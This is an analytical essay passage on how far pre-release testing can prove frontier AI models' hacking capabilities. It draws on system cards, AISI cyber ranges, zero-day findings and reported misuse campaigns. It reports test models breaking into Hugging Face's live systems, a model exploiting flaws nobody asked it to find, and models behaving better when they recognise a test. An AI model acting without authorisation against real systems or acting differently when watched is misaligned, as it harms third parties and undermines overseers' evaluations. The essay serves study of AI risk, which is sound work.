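Anthropic also ran only some of its cyber tests on Opus 4.1, and its *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives the lack of a threshold as the reason. Those tests were automated, and the company arranged no new testing by governments because it considered the model a small improvement on Opus 4. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 challenges from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag exercises, and Opus 4 had solved 16. This was most of what Anthropic had published about the hacking ability of Opus 4.1, which the spies may have used.

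The Sonnet 4.5 results are harder to reconcile with the espionage campaign. Anthropic published the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* about two weeks after it noticed the attackers. Sonnet 4.5 was better at hacking than earlier Claude models on almost every measure, but it solved almost none of the expert-level challenges, and on five ranges neither it nor any other model tested obtained anything important. Anthropic took this as a sign of "a critical gap" in the model's ability to carry out mostly autonomous attacks from start to finish. Six weeks later, Anthropic reported that Claude, presumably in some earlier version, had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a real campaign.

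Both statements can be true. Anthropic had given Opus 4 specialised attack software on the ranges, but it gave Sonnet 4.5 only a command line and standard security tools. The GTG-1002 attackers had built their own specialised software and approved the important steps. Anthropic was testing whether the model could run an attack alone, which the attackers never needed it to do. Still, someone who read the card in September would probably not have expected the November report.

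### Ranges without defenders

Cyber ranges are among the most realistic cyber tests because they require a model to combine many skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

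The test range had no active defenders or defensive software, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms on a real network. The testers also gave the model network access at the start. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, but said it was not sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Failures can be just as hard to interpret. Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's other range, which simulates an industrial control system. But it got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would attack industrial equipment.

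A range can also make a model look less dangerous than it is, because a real attacker can try many targets and needs to succeed against only a few. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into any given network, and each attempt is independent. Anthropic allowed five attempts on each range, and the model would fail all five with a probability of 0.95⁵, or 77%. Even with five attempts on each of five ranges, it would have a 28% chance of failing every time. An attacker who used the same model against 30 organisations, roughly the number that GTG-1002 targeted, would get into at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

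### Saturation

In February 2025, Sonnet 3.7 solved 35.9% of the Cybench challenges when it had ten attempts at each. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% in September. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was solving every challenge that Anthropic gave it on every attempt, and Anthropic declared the benchmark no longer informative enough. Cybench had gone from hard to useless in 14 months. (Anthropic also discovered that it had been marking some correct answers wrong, so some of its earlier scores were probably too low.)

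David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, had reached the same view of public cyber benchmarks by the end of 2025. He told Axios, in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, that the company's agents had surpassed all of them within four weeks. He thought testers were still "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous under real conditions. Armadin sells testing that it presumably considers better, but AISI, which doesn't sell testing, has had similar trouble. The longest task in its narrow cyber tests would take a person 12 hours. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on the longest tasks almost every time, so AISI could not tell how quickly they would start to fail on longer ones.

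Once nearly every new model passes a test, a pass is about equally likely whether or not the model has the dangerous capability, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. A pass also may not reflect skill. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95%, the developers may be training on the benchmark.

Replacing a saturated test can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the AI testing company EquiStamp, was asked to build a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark using serious, unpublished flaws. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that to do this responsibly, he would have to buy information about zero-days at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

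Anthropic admitted in the Mythos Preview card that the model had saturated many of its most objective tests, which left it with weaker methods that rely more on judgement. These included looking for acceleration in the trend of past scores, which it called "highly noisy and backward-looking", and collecting reports from its own staff, which it called "inherently subjective". It also said that it had found, late in the process, oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model.

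Staff impressions of a model can mislead. In the first weeks that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally, employees claimed several times that it had independently produced a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. In some apparent discoveries, the model had competently carried out a person's idea. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, mainly because staff had used it every day and it did not seem close to replacing them. The company was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

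That judgement was about research, though. In cyber, where tests were also saturated, Anthropic responded by trying the model on real software and got a much clearer answer. A saturated test leaves a question open only until someone finds a better test, and how hard that is varies.

### Tools, computing budgets and time

A model's test score depends partly on the tools and computing power the testers gave it. Anthropic warned in the Sonnet 4.5 system card that looser limits, better supporting software and repeated attempts might already add up to "a sizable overhang", meaning ability that existing tests did not capture.

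CyberGym is a benchmark in which models reproduce known flaws in real software. The public version limits spending to $2 per attempt. When Anthropic relaxed this limit and gave Sonnet 4.5 30 attempts at each task, the model did significantly better. The attempts cost $1.53 each on average, or about $46 per task. Criminals could afford that, and intelligence agencies could spend far more.

AISI has studied in more detail how performance depends on the computing budget, which it measures in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. No model that AISI tested could finish "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. A fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, so a failure may mean that the model could have succeeded with more tokens. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026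 and found that each tenfold increase in the budget produced roughly the same amount of extra progress. The gains had not levelled off at the highest budgets tested, and Mythos Preview was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

Testers always stop at some budget and an attacker might not, so it is difficult to say what a model cannot do. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its narrow tasks so that it can compare them fairly. The limit understates the models' ability, but without it they succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate the length of task they can handle.

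However, most tasks do not need enormous token budgets. The Decoder reported, in *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, that models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only with more than 10 million tokens. The problem is worst for long, complicated attacks, which also worry developers most.

A model's abilities can grow after release, even if the model itself does not change, because other people build better software around it. The developer cannot test the model with that software before release because it does not exist yet. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared bare models with agents that used the best outside software. The agents' advantage was largest in late 2024, when such software raised the average success rate on a set of programming tasks by almost 40%. Historically, the newest bare model had not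 matched the best agent built on the previous generation. The gap had narrowed by late 2025, though AISI was unsure why.

Testers also have little time. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they now got days with a new model before its release, down from weeks. They often had to share one connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits, which makes the long, expensive runs that AISI recommends nearly impossible. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, thought these problems arose because companies give access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said.

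Too little time can make a result ambiguous even when the test is good. Outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem to see whether it would rediscover the five key insights. It found four, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers attributed missing the fifth partly to poor judgement and overconfidence and partly to the time limit, so it is unclear whether the model would have found it with another week.

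Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved unusually well when it recognised a test, so its behaviour in tests is a less reliable guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

Small budgets, basic tools and short deadlines tend to make a model look weaker than it is, so they are good reasons to distrust a negative result. But a model that succeeds despite these limits has still succeeded. The limits therefore weaken rule-out evidence far more than rule-in evidence, and premise 1, on the strict reading, is about rule-in evidence. The lack of defenders on ranges is a better argument for the premise because it casts doubt on successes.

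### From a score to a real attacker

Even a perfect measurement of what a model can do would not show what a particular person could do with it. For example, Anthropic wrote in explaining its Opus 4 tests that hacking web applications is relatively forgiving, so a model could provide meaningful uplift "even with moderate success rates". Opus 4 solved 12 of the 15 web challenges, including all 11 easy ones. Anthropic also thought that a model that solved a network challenge only after many attempts might be of little use to novices, who need it to do everything, but could still help experts.

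In hindsight, these comments fit the two campaigns fairly well. In the tests, the model was good at easy tasks, unreliable at harder ones and potentially useful to a skilled user. The tests could not show whether such a person would try to misuse it, what software they would build, or how patient they would be with its mistakes.

A person's help can make a large difference over a long attack. Suppose that an attack has 32 steps, like AISI's range, and that a model has a 95% chance of completing each one. The model alone would finish with a probability of 0.95³², or 19%. If a person could rescue it from half of its failures, the chance of completing each step would rise to 97.5% and the chance of finishing to 44%. A very skilled person who could rescue it from nine failures in ten would raise the chance of finishing to 85%. The model is the same in all three cases. (Real steps are not equally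 difficult, and some mistakes would alert the victim and end the attack.)

Uplift trials can partly measure how much a model would help an attacker, but they are slow and the volunteers may not resemble real attackers. Test scores are an especially weak guide to real outcomes in biology, because so much depends on laboratory work.

### A thousand testers and ten million users

Far more people use a model after release than can test it beforehand. Suppose one user in a million would think of a certain misuse and carry it out. The probability that a group of *n* people includes at least one such user is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

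| Number of people | Expected number who would do it | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | Over 99.99% |

If one user in a million would attempt a particular misuse, and testers were a random sample of users, a developer with 1,000 testers would have about a 0.1% chance of catching it before release. Another thousand testers would raise that only to 0.2%. Among ten million users after release, someone would almost certainly attempt it. The Frontier Model Forum makes a milder version of this point when it suggests that developers can learn about risks by watching how a wider community uses released models.

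This is a good reason to expect surprises about misuse, but it may still be possible to test for the underlying capability. Testers are not a random sample of users, and they do not need a criminal's motives. Suppose one person in 100 has the skill to carry out the task with the model's help, and only one in 10,000 of those people would want to. That again gives one user in a million, but about ten of the 1,000 testers would have the skill, and the developer could ask them to try.

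The calculation is more worrying when a misuse is rare because hardly anyone would think of it. Nobody can assign testers a task that nobody has thought of. Choosing specialists as testers helps. If each is a thousand times more likely than an ordinary user to have the idea, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 specialists will have it, but still a 37% chance that it first occurs to a user.

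The espionage campaign does not look like a surprise of this kind. The attackers relied mostly on familiar tools, and Anthropic had described a similar scenario in May. But it had not published a test that combined Claude with purpose-built attack software, skilled operators and a large number of defended networks. Such a test would not have required a criminal, because organisations can agree to one on their own live networks. However, finding 30 willing to take part would probably have taken longer than the few days that testers often get.

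## Cases in which the proof came before release

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each tested an unreleased model on software in real use. Both models found zero-days and turned them into working attacks. One clear case of this kind would refute the claim that conclusive proof comes only after release.

### What Anthropic found in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Because they were worried about the model's general abilities, they first spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's own systems. They had not done this for any earlier model.

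In tests, Anthropic had the model look for unknown flaws in open-source and closed-source programs, including major operating systems and web browsers, under arrangements that authorised the work. The model needed little human direction, and in many cases it found a flaw and then wrote a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to make a program do something it should not.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and an attacker needs both. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos Preview's exploits, because the model could combine several partial ones into a complete attack. They added that no public test of exploit-writing was hard enough for the model at the time, so the company relied on zero-days as evidence.

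One of Anthropic's tests used a set of bugs in the Firefox browser that the older Claude Opus 4.6 had found but had managed to exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably across the test's 250 trials. Nearly all its successes used the same two bugs, so the trials provided less evidence than 250 independent trials would have. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, the model still did better than its predecessors, and overall it exploited four different bugs to Opus 4.6's one. The test also left out some of the browser's outer defences, so a success would not have been enough to take over a user's computer.

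Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations that maintain important software, rather than releasing it generally. The programme, called Project Glasswing, allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. The evidence was strong enough to change how Anthropic released the model, although the company said in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this.

Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step cyber range in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI also reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

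AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, this version also finished the industrial range, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. The rise from three successes to six on the corporate range could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six of them about 18% of the time. The industrial result doesn't depend on such a comparison, because one complete run shows that a model can finish the range.

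In a harder test by outside partners, the model found no new way out of a properly configured and fully updated sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a program.

### Was it hype?

Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, as some had after the November 2025 report. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level, according to AISI tests described in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI had released the model, and no catastrophe had followed.

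Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the most careful attempt to settle this from public evidence. It reaches different conclusions about the two skills.

Epoch measured exploit-writing by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and plotting models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap slightly, so the index alone leaves some doubt about how far apart the two models were.

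Epoch also found that much of the disagreement arose because people had tested two different versions of Mythos Preview, an early one and a stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners in April. The early version was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the benchmarks in the comparison were also nearly saturated, which hid the difference between GPT-5.5 and the stronger version.

Newer benchmarks showed the difference between Mythos Preview and other models more clearly. ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws, all since repaired, in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview achieved the highest level of control on 21 of them. No other model did so with the benchmark's standard software, although one did twice with proprietary software. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws with a two-hour limit for each, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 by the intended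 route and Opus 4.6 on 15.

These results are only partly independent of Anthropic. Anthropic itself ran the Claude models on ExploitBench, and its researchers contributed to ExploitGym. But academics at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built ExploitBench, and Anthropic gave them the complete transcripts so they could verify the results.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch counted the serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 notable organisations and found that the total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, which funded far more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. AISLE, a security startup, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased,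 though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

The sceptics' best example is curl, a widely used library for transferring data and one of the most heavily audited pieces of software. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before getting access to Mythos Preview. The new model found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

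Other organisations were more enthusiastic. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although it found no new types of flaw. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found that it raised few false alarms, and the curl maintainers apparently agreed, despite receiving four false alarms themselves. These organisations were Anthropic's partners, so their praise may partly reflect politeness. Epoch concluded that the model was much better than its predecessors at writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was probably mainly that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at distinguishing serious flaws from minor ones.

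Most of this debate was about whether Mythos Preview was a leap over earlier models, but rule-in evidence does not require a leap. If GPT-5.5 was just as good at breaking into software, that was a reason to worry about GPT-5.5 as well. The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release does not prove much either because, as explained earlier, one can learn little from a year without one.

Curl's experience is similar. It is good evidence that Mythos Preview added little to the tools curl's maintainers already had, but weak evidence that the model could not find flaws, because there may have been few left to find. It is also reassuring that the maintainers could examine the model's findings, reject most of them and say publicly that they were unimpressed.

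### GPT-6 Astra, from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

Anthropic had no written cyber threshold for Mythos Preview. OpenAI had one, so its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, is a better test of whether a developer can establish before release that a model has reached a stated threshold.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

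- It can find zero-days and write working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened and critical real-world systems, without human intervention. ("Hardened" means set up to resist attack.)
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from beginning to end when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High for cyber capability. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of results from its model Astra, it decided that it could no longer rule out Critical, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Without waiting for a firmer answer, the company tightened security around the model, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent for risky actions, and stopped internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements.

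Less than four weeks later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave a firmer answer, announcing that the model "meets" the Critical threshold. It was the first model the company had placed at that level. OpenAI released it widely two days later with stronger safeguards, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). So OpenAI established the capability, by its own standard, before the general public could use the model.

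Several results contributed to the decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the benchmark on which Mythos Preview had reached the top level for about half the flaws. OpenAI doubted this score because the flaws were public and Astra might have seen material about them in training, so it built a version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, between June and August 2026. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. During the test it also used two flaws that nobody had asked it to find, and both were zero-days.

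OpenAI then had experts test Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. One attack escaped the browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. In the operating system, the model went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

These findings clearly show that Astra could find and exploit zero-days, but it is less clear whether they show that it met the written definition. OpenAI did not say which condition Astra had met, although most of the published evidence concerns zero-days. The definition refers to "many" critical systems, but the announcement gave detailed results for only a few. The definition also requires the model to work without human intervention. OpenAI's plainer summary is a little easier to satisfy, because it refers to a model with "the right tools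 and access" and no person "guiding each step".

OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, and it had reasons to avoid the rating, which had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Still, someone could accept every finding and dispute the rating, because while others can check that a particular flaw was found, it takes judgement to decide whether a set of discoveries amounts to "many hardened real-world critical systems".

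### What outside testers found

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI to evaluate Astra. Its main test, FrontierCyber, has 226 tasks on current software and hardware. The tasks contain no planted weaknesses, and some can be solved only by discovering a new weakness. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

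| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on hard tasks than on medium ones, so the difficulty ratings are evidently only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model. Astra's gains were large in every category except the last. Irregular also found that Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than Sol's, assuming the same price per token for both.

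While attempting these tasks, Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed. One was in a widely used database system, including its latest version. Others were in a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device. Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main defences, and a real attacker would have needed another flaw to get past it.

Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of a hardened browser and operating system, though the two companies may have meant different things by "hardened", or OpenAI's experts may have given the model more help or time. Irregular's finding does not disprove the zero-day discoveries, but it is another reason to be less sure about the Critical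 rating than about those discoveries.

The evidence that Astra could attack a whole network came later. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described tests on a new range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI had built its earlier ranges around deliberate weaknesses but planted none in Zero Energy, so a model had to find its own way through. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

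| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest of 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Many headlines used these best-case figures.

Twelve successes in a row is strong evidence of reliability on this range, because a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing it. The models also formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired tools when existing ones did not work. AISI had never seen models behave in quite this way on its ranges.

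AISI considered its results to support the Critical rating. They bear mainly on the condition about carrying out a new attack given only a general goal, for which OpenAI had published less evidence in September. However, AISI set up the range incorrectly, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models still had no login details but in effect began as though an attacker already had a foothold. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and failed every time, so the head start can't fully explain Astra's success. Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

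The timing of these results affects how useful they are as a counterexample. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, a few days before OpenAI launched it, so that proof came before release. But AISI published it about two weeks after the launch, and by then GPT-6 Astra had been publicly available for almost three months. Proof "before release" can therefore mean that the developer and a government knew before the launch and the public found out later.

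### Why a zero-day can settle the question

A model that finds a zero-day and writes a working exploit for it has done much of what an attacker would want from it. A criminal would look for the same flaw in the same software but use the exploit on a victim, whereas the tester reports the flaw to the people who can fix it. In most other tests, the model only does something similar to the dangerous task, and someone has to argue how similar it is.

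A model is also very unlikely to produce a working exploit by guessing, though it can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question about hacking. Contamination is less of a problem too, since a flaw no one has discovered cannot have appeared in the model's training data. For these reasons, the two accidental zero-days in OpenAI's test were in some ways better evidence than the perfect score on ExploitBench.

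Outsiders can also check the claim. A software maintainer can run the exploit to see whether it works, look up whether it was already known, and fix the flaw. The maintainer doesn't need to trust the AI company or know anything about AI. In the 2025 campaigns, by contrast, the best evidence of Claude's role was records that only Anthropic had.

The likelihood ratio described at the beginning shows how strong such evidence can be. Suppose a model with the ability has only a 50% chance of producing a confirmed zero-day exploit in the time available, because searches are often unlucky. Suppose also that a model without the ability has a 0.1% chance of appearing to produce one, perhaps because a researcher did the decisive part and forgot to mention it. The result would then be 500 times as likely from a model with the ability as from one without it.

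likelihood ratio = 0.5 / 0.001 = 500

An observer who began at 20% would have odds of 0.25 × 500 = 125, or a probability of just over 99%. If false results were five times as common, the probability would still be 96%, which meets the 95% standard that neither the positive test nor the reported attack met in the earlier example. A real test also usually produces more than one zero-day. Once several independent maintainers have confirmed flaws in different programs, it is very hard to doubt that the model can find them.

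The one weak point in this evidence is that it's hard to tell how much humans contributed. A working exploit proves that somebody or something wrote it, but to credit the model, observers need to know how much direction it had, and for this they still depend partly on the developer's records. Independent testing reduces that dependence. Irregular got zero-days from Astra without relying on OpenAI's account of its own experiments. AISI's runs on Zero Energy are even stronger evidence, because the models worked without human help.

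A failed search for zero-days is much weaker evidence about a model's capability than a successful one. If the model finds nothing, the software may have few vulnerabilities, or the model may have needed a larger budget. With the same illustrative numbers, failing to find a zero-day would lower the probability that the model has the capability only from 20% to about 11%.

The outside check also takes time. Publishing a flaw before maintainers have repaired it would help attackers, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular all withheld technical details. Meanwhile, the public has to take the discovery on trust. The number of reports can also overwhelm maintainers. In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single automated run that confirmed 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system on which much of the internet runs, and wrote repairs for them. The run cost $1.2 million, or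 about $1,270 per flaw. A developer can therefore use this kind of test to repair flaws as well as find them, though someone still has to review the repairs.

### Real harm before release

These tests count against the argument's conclusion, but not against premise 3, that malicious use requires release. But the argument depends on a plainly false claim, that nobody can see what a model does to a real target until it has been released and someone misuses it.

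In Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic gave a model a limited release to partners, who used its dangerous capability to repair real software. They learned a good deal about how well the model worked, and there were no victims.

In the other example, the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got into part of Hugging Face's live systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. This case is much more troubling because it involved real harm, even though there was no malicious user.

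The intrusion is about as direct evidence of capability as a criminal case, and in one respect it is better, because the developer could examine its own test afterwards instead of guessing what an attacker had done elsewhere. Hugging Face had also investigated the intrusion before anyone knew whose models were responsible, so there were two separate accounts to compare. There was also no skilled criminal whose contribution had to be separated from that of the models.

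*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reached real systems during security tests that summer. By September, OpenAI was treating misuse and unauthorised action by a model as separate routes to severe harm, and noted that unauthorised action is a risk during development as well as after release.

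Nobody should want proof of this kind. Hugging Face was harmed before the model was released. The argument in premises wrongly assumes that waiting for proof means waiting for release, and that a developer can avoid real harm by keeping a model to itself until it knows more.

### Defended networks and real attackers

Finding zero-days proves that a model can break software, but breaking into an organisation and staying there is a larger task. The Zero Energy network had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. It was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

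Irregular's results suggest that the missing security team matters, because a zero-day can help an attacker get past the defences without necessarily keeping the attacker hidden. On a set of narrower exercises, Astra had a 100% average success rate at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On evasion it scored 52%, nearly the same as Sol's 51%. Astra had become much better at breaking in but hardly any better at avoiding detection.

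AISI described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and it is probably right. The next version of the range is supposed to have separate tests for an attacker who starts outside the network and one who already has a foothold. That should show how much the setup error mattered, but it won't by itself answer the question about human defenders.

If a model can do the whole job from a general goal, a person with no hacking skill who can use it freely gains nearly everything the model can do. This is uplift, and no trial with volunteers is needed to show it. It is much less clear what the model adds for an intelligence agency that already employs people who find zero-days. Cheng and colleagues expected exploit-writing to need far less expertise as models like Mythos Preview became common, which seems likely, but they did not measure how well people with different levels of skill did with the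 model's help.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so its results do not show what a criminal could get from the public version. OpenAI reported that, in its own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to get around its cyber restrictions, up from 59% for Sol. The company also monitors accounts and limits the most advanced uses to approved people. Measuring the danger of the released product would require testing the model and its safeguards together.

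Tests also cannot establish whether attackers will bother to use a capability. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported at the start of November that software makers were finding and repairing flaws at record rates, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks that exploited them. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. However, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), none of these attacks used new weaknesses, and the agency attributed the attackers' falling costs largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The attackers were therefore mostly not using the ability that Anthropic and OpenAI had proved.

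## Misuse reported since 2025, and how late it becomes visible

Two campaigns reported by one company provide little evidence for judging premise 2, that observed malicious use is not ambiguous. Much more evidence was available by the end of 2026. The most detailed source is a report that Anthropic released on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the cases because they were notable or new, so they are not typical of misuse.

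### Three hacking operations

Anthropic linked GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. It found that the hackers had attacked or planned to attack more than 20 organisations, mostly government, defence and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They stole software for a drone's vision system and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. They used AI at every stage, including to check whether security products recognised their malware and to rebuild it if so.

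GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, who targeted roughly fifty organisations. They got into an education company and a retailer, and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. They also had Claude search for flaws in security products, even while they were away from their computers. According to Anthropic, these searches found several zero-days, which the group confirmed in its own laboratory. This is weaker evidence than confirmation by a software maintainer, but it suggests that attackers did not need a model as strong as Mythos Preview to start finding zero-days with AI.

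GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several criminals it suspected of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same criminal then collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, an attacker went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

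These cases leave little doubt that very different kinds of people can use Claude effectively against real targets. They are weaker evidence of uplift. Anthropic wrote that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", but some of the attackers were Russian intelligence officers, who are not novices. Two members of GTG-10007 were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had been an intern at a security company.

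A lone hacktivist, GTG-50029, may be a better example. This person tracked 42 targets, many of them connected with European politics, and gained access to at least 14, or 33%. The 2025 espionage campaign had a success rate of about 13% if it succeeded four times in 30, but its targets were probably much better defended. Anthropic did not establish what the hacktivist could have done without AI.

Anthropic also noted that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. The share of an attack that the AI ran is therefore a poor guide to how much damage the attack did.

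### What 832 banned accounts show

Most misuse is very different from these operations. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studies 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compares each user's activity with a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques and gives the user a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted, so a user with no known victim can still score highly.

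About 69% of the 832 users had Claude help them develop tools for attacks, usually malicious software, but only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a victim's network. This difference matters for premise 2 because a record of someone writing malicious software shows that the model can do a harmful task, but not that the software ever worked on anyone. The typical case of observed misuse is therefore ambiguous in much the same way as a test.

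The share of users with a medium score or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues thought that better detection might explain part of the increase. For better detection to explain all of it, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching and documenting the riskier users relative to the rest, because the odds that an account in the sample was medium risk or higher rose from 0.50 to 1.28. That is possible, because the study included only accounts the company had enough detail about, and its investigators may have learned to collect more.

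The study also found that users' technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of their risk score (r = 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation). Guru and colleagues concluded that the people who get the most out of AI are not necessarily the most skilled. This may be true, but the score measures how worried Anthropic was about an account. It does not compare what users did with what they could have done without Claude, so it can't settle the question of uplift.

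### What outsiders could confirm

The Russian operation is the best example of outside confirmation. On 31 July 2026, six weeks before Anthropic's report, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign that intercepted hotel guests' internet traffic. Microsoft attributed it to a branch of Midnight Blizzard and wrote that AI had supported "a significant portion" of the operations. Anthropic described the same campaign and cited Microsoft's report.

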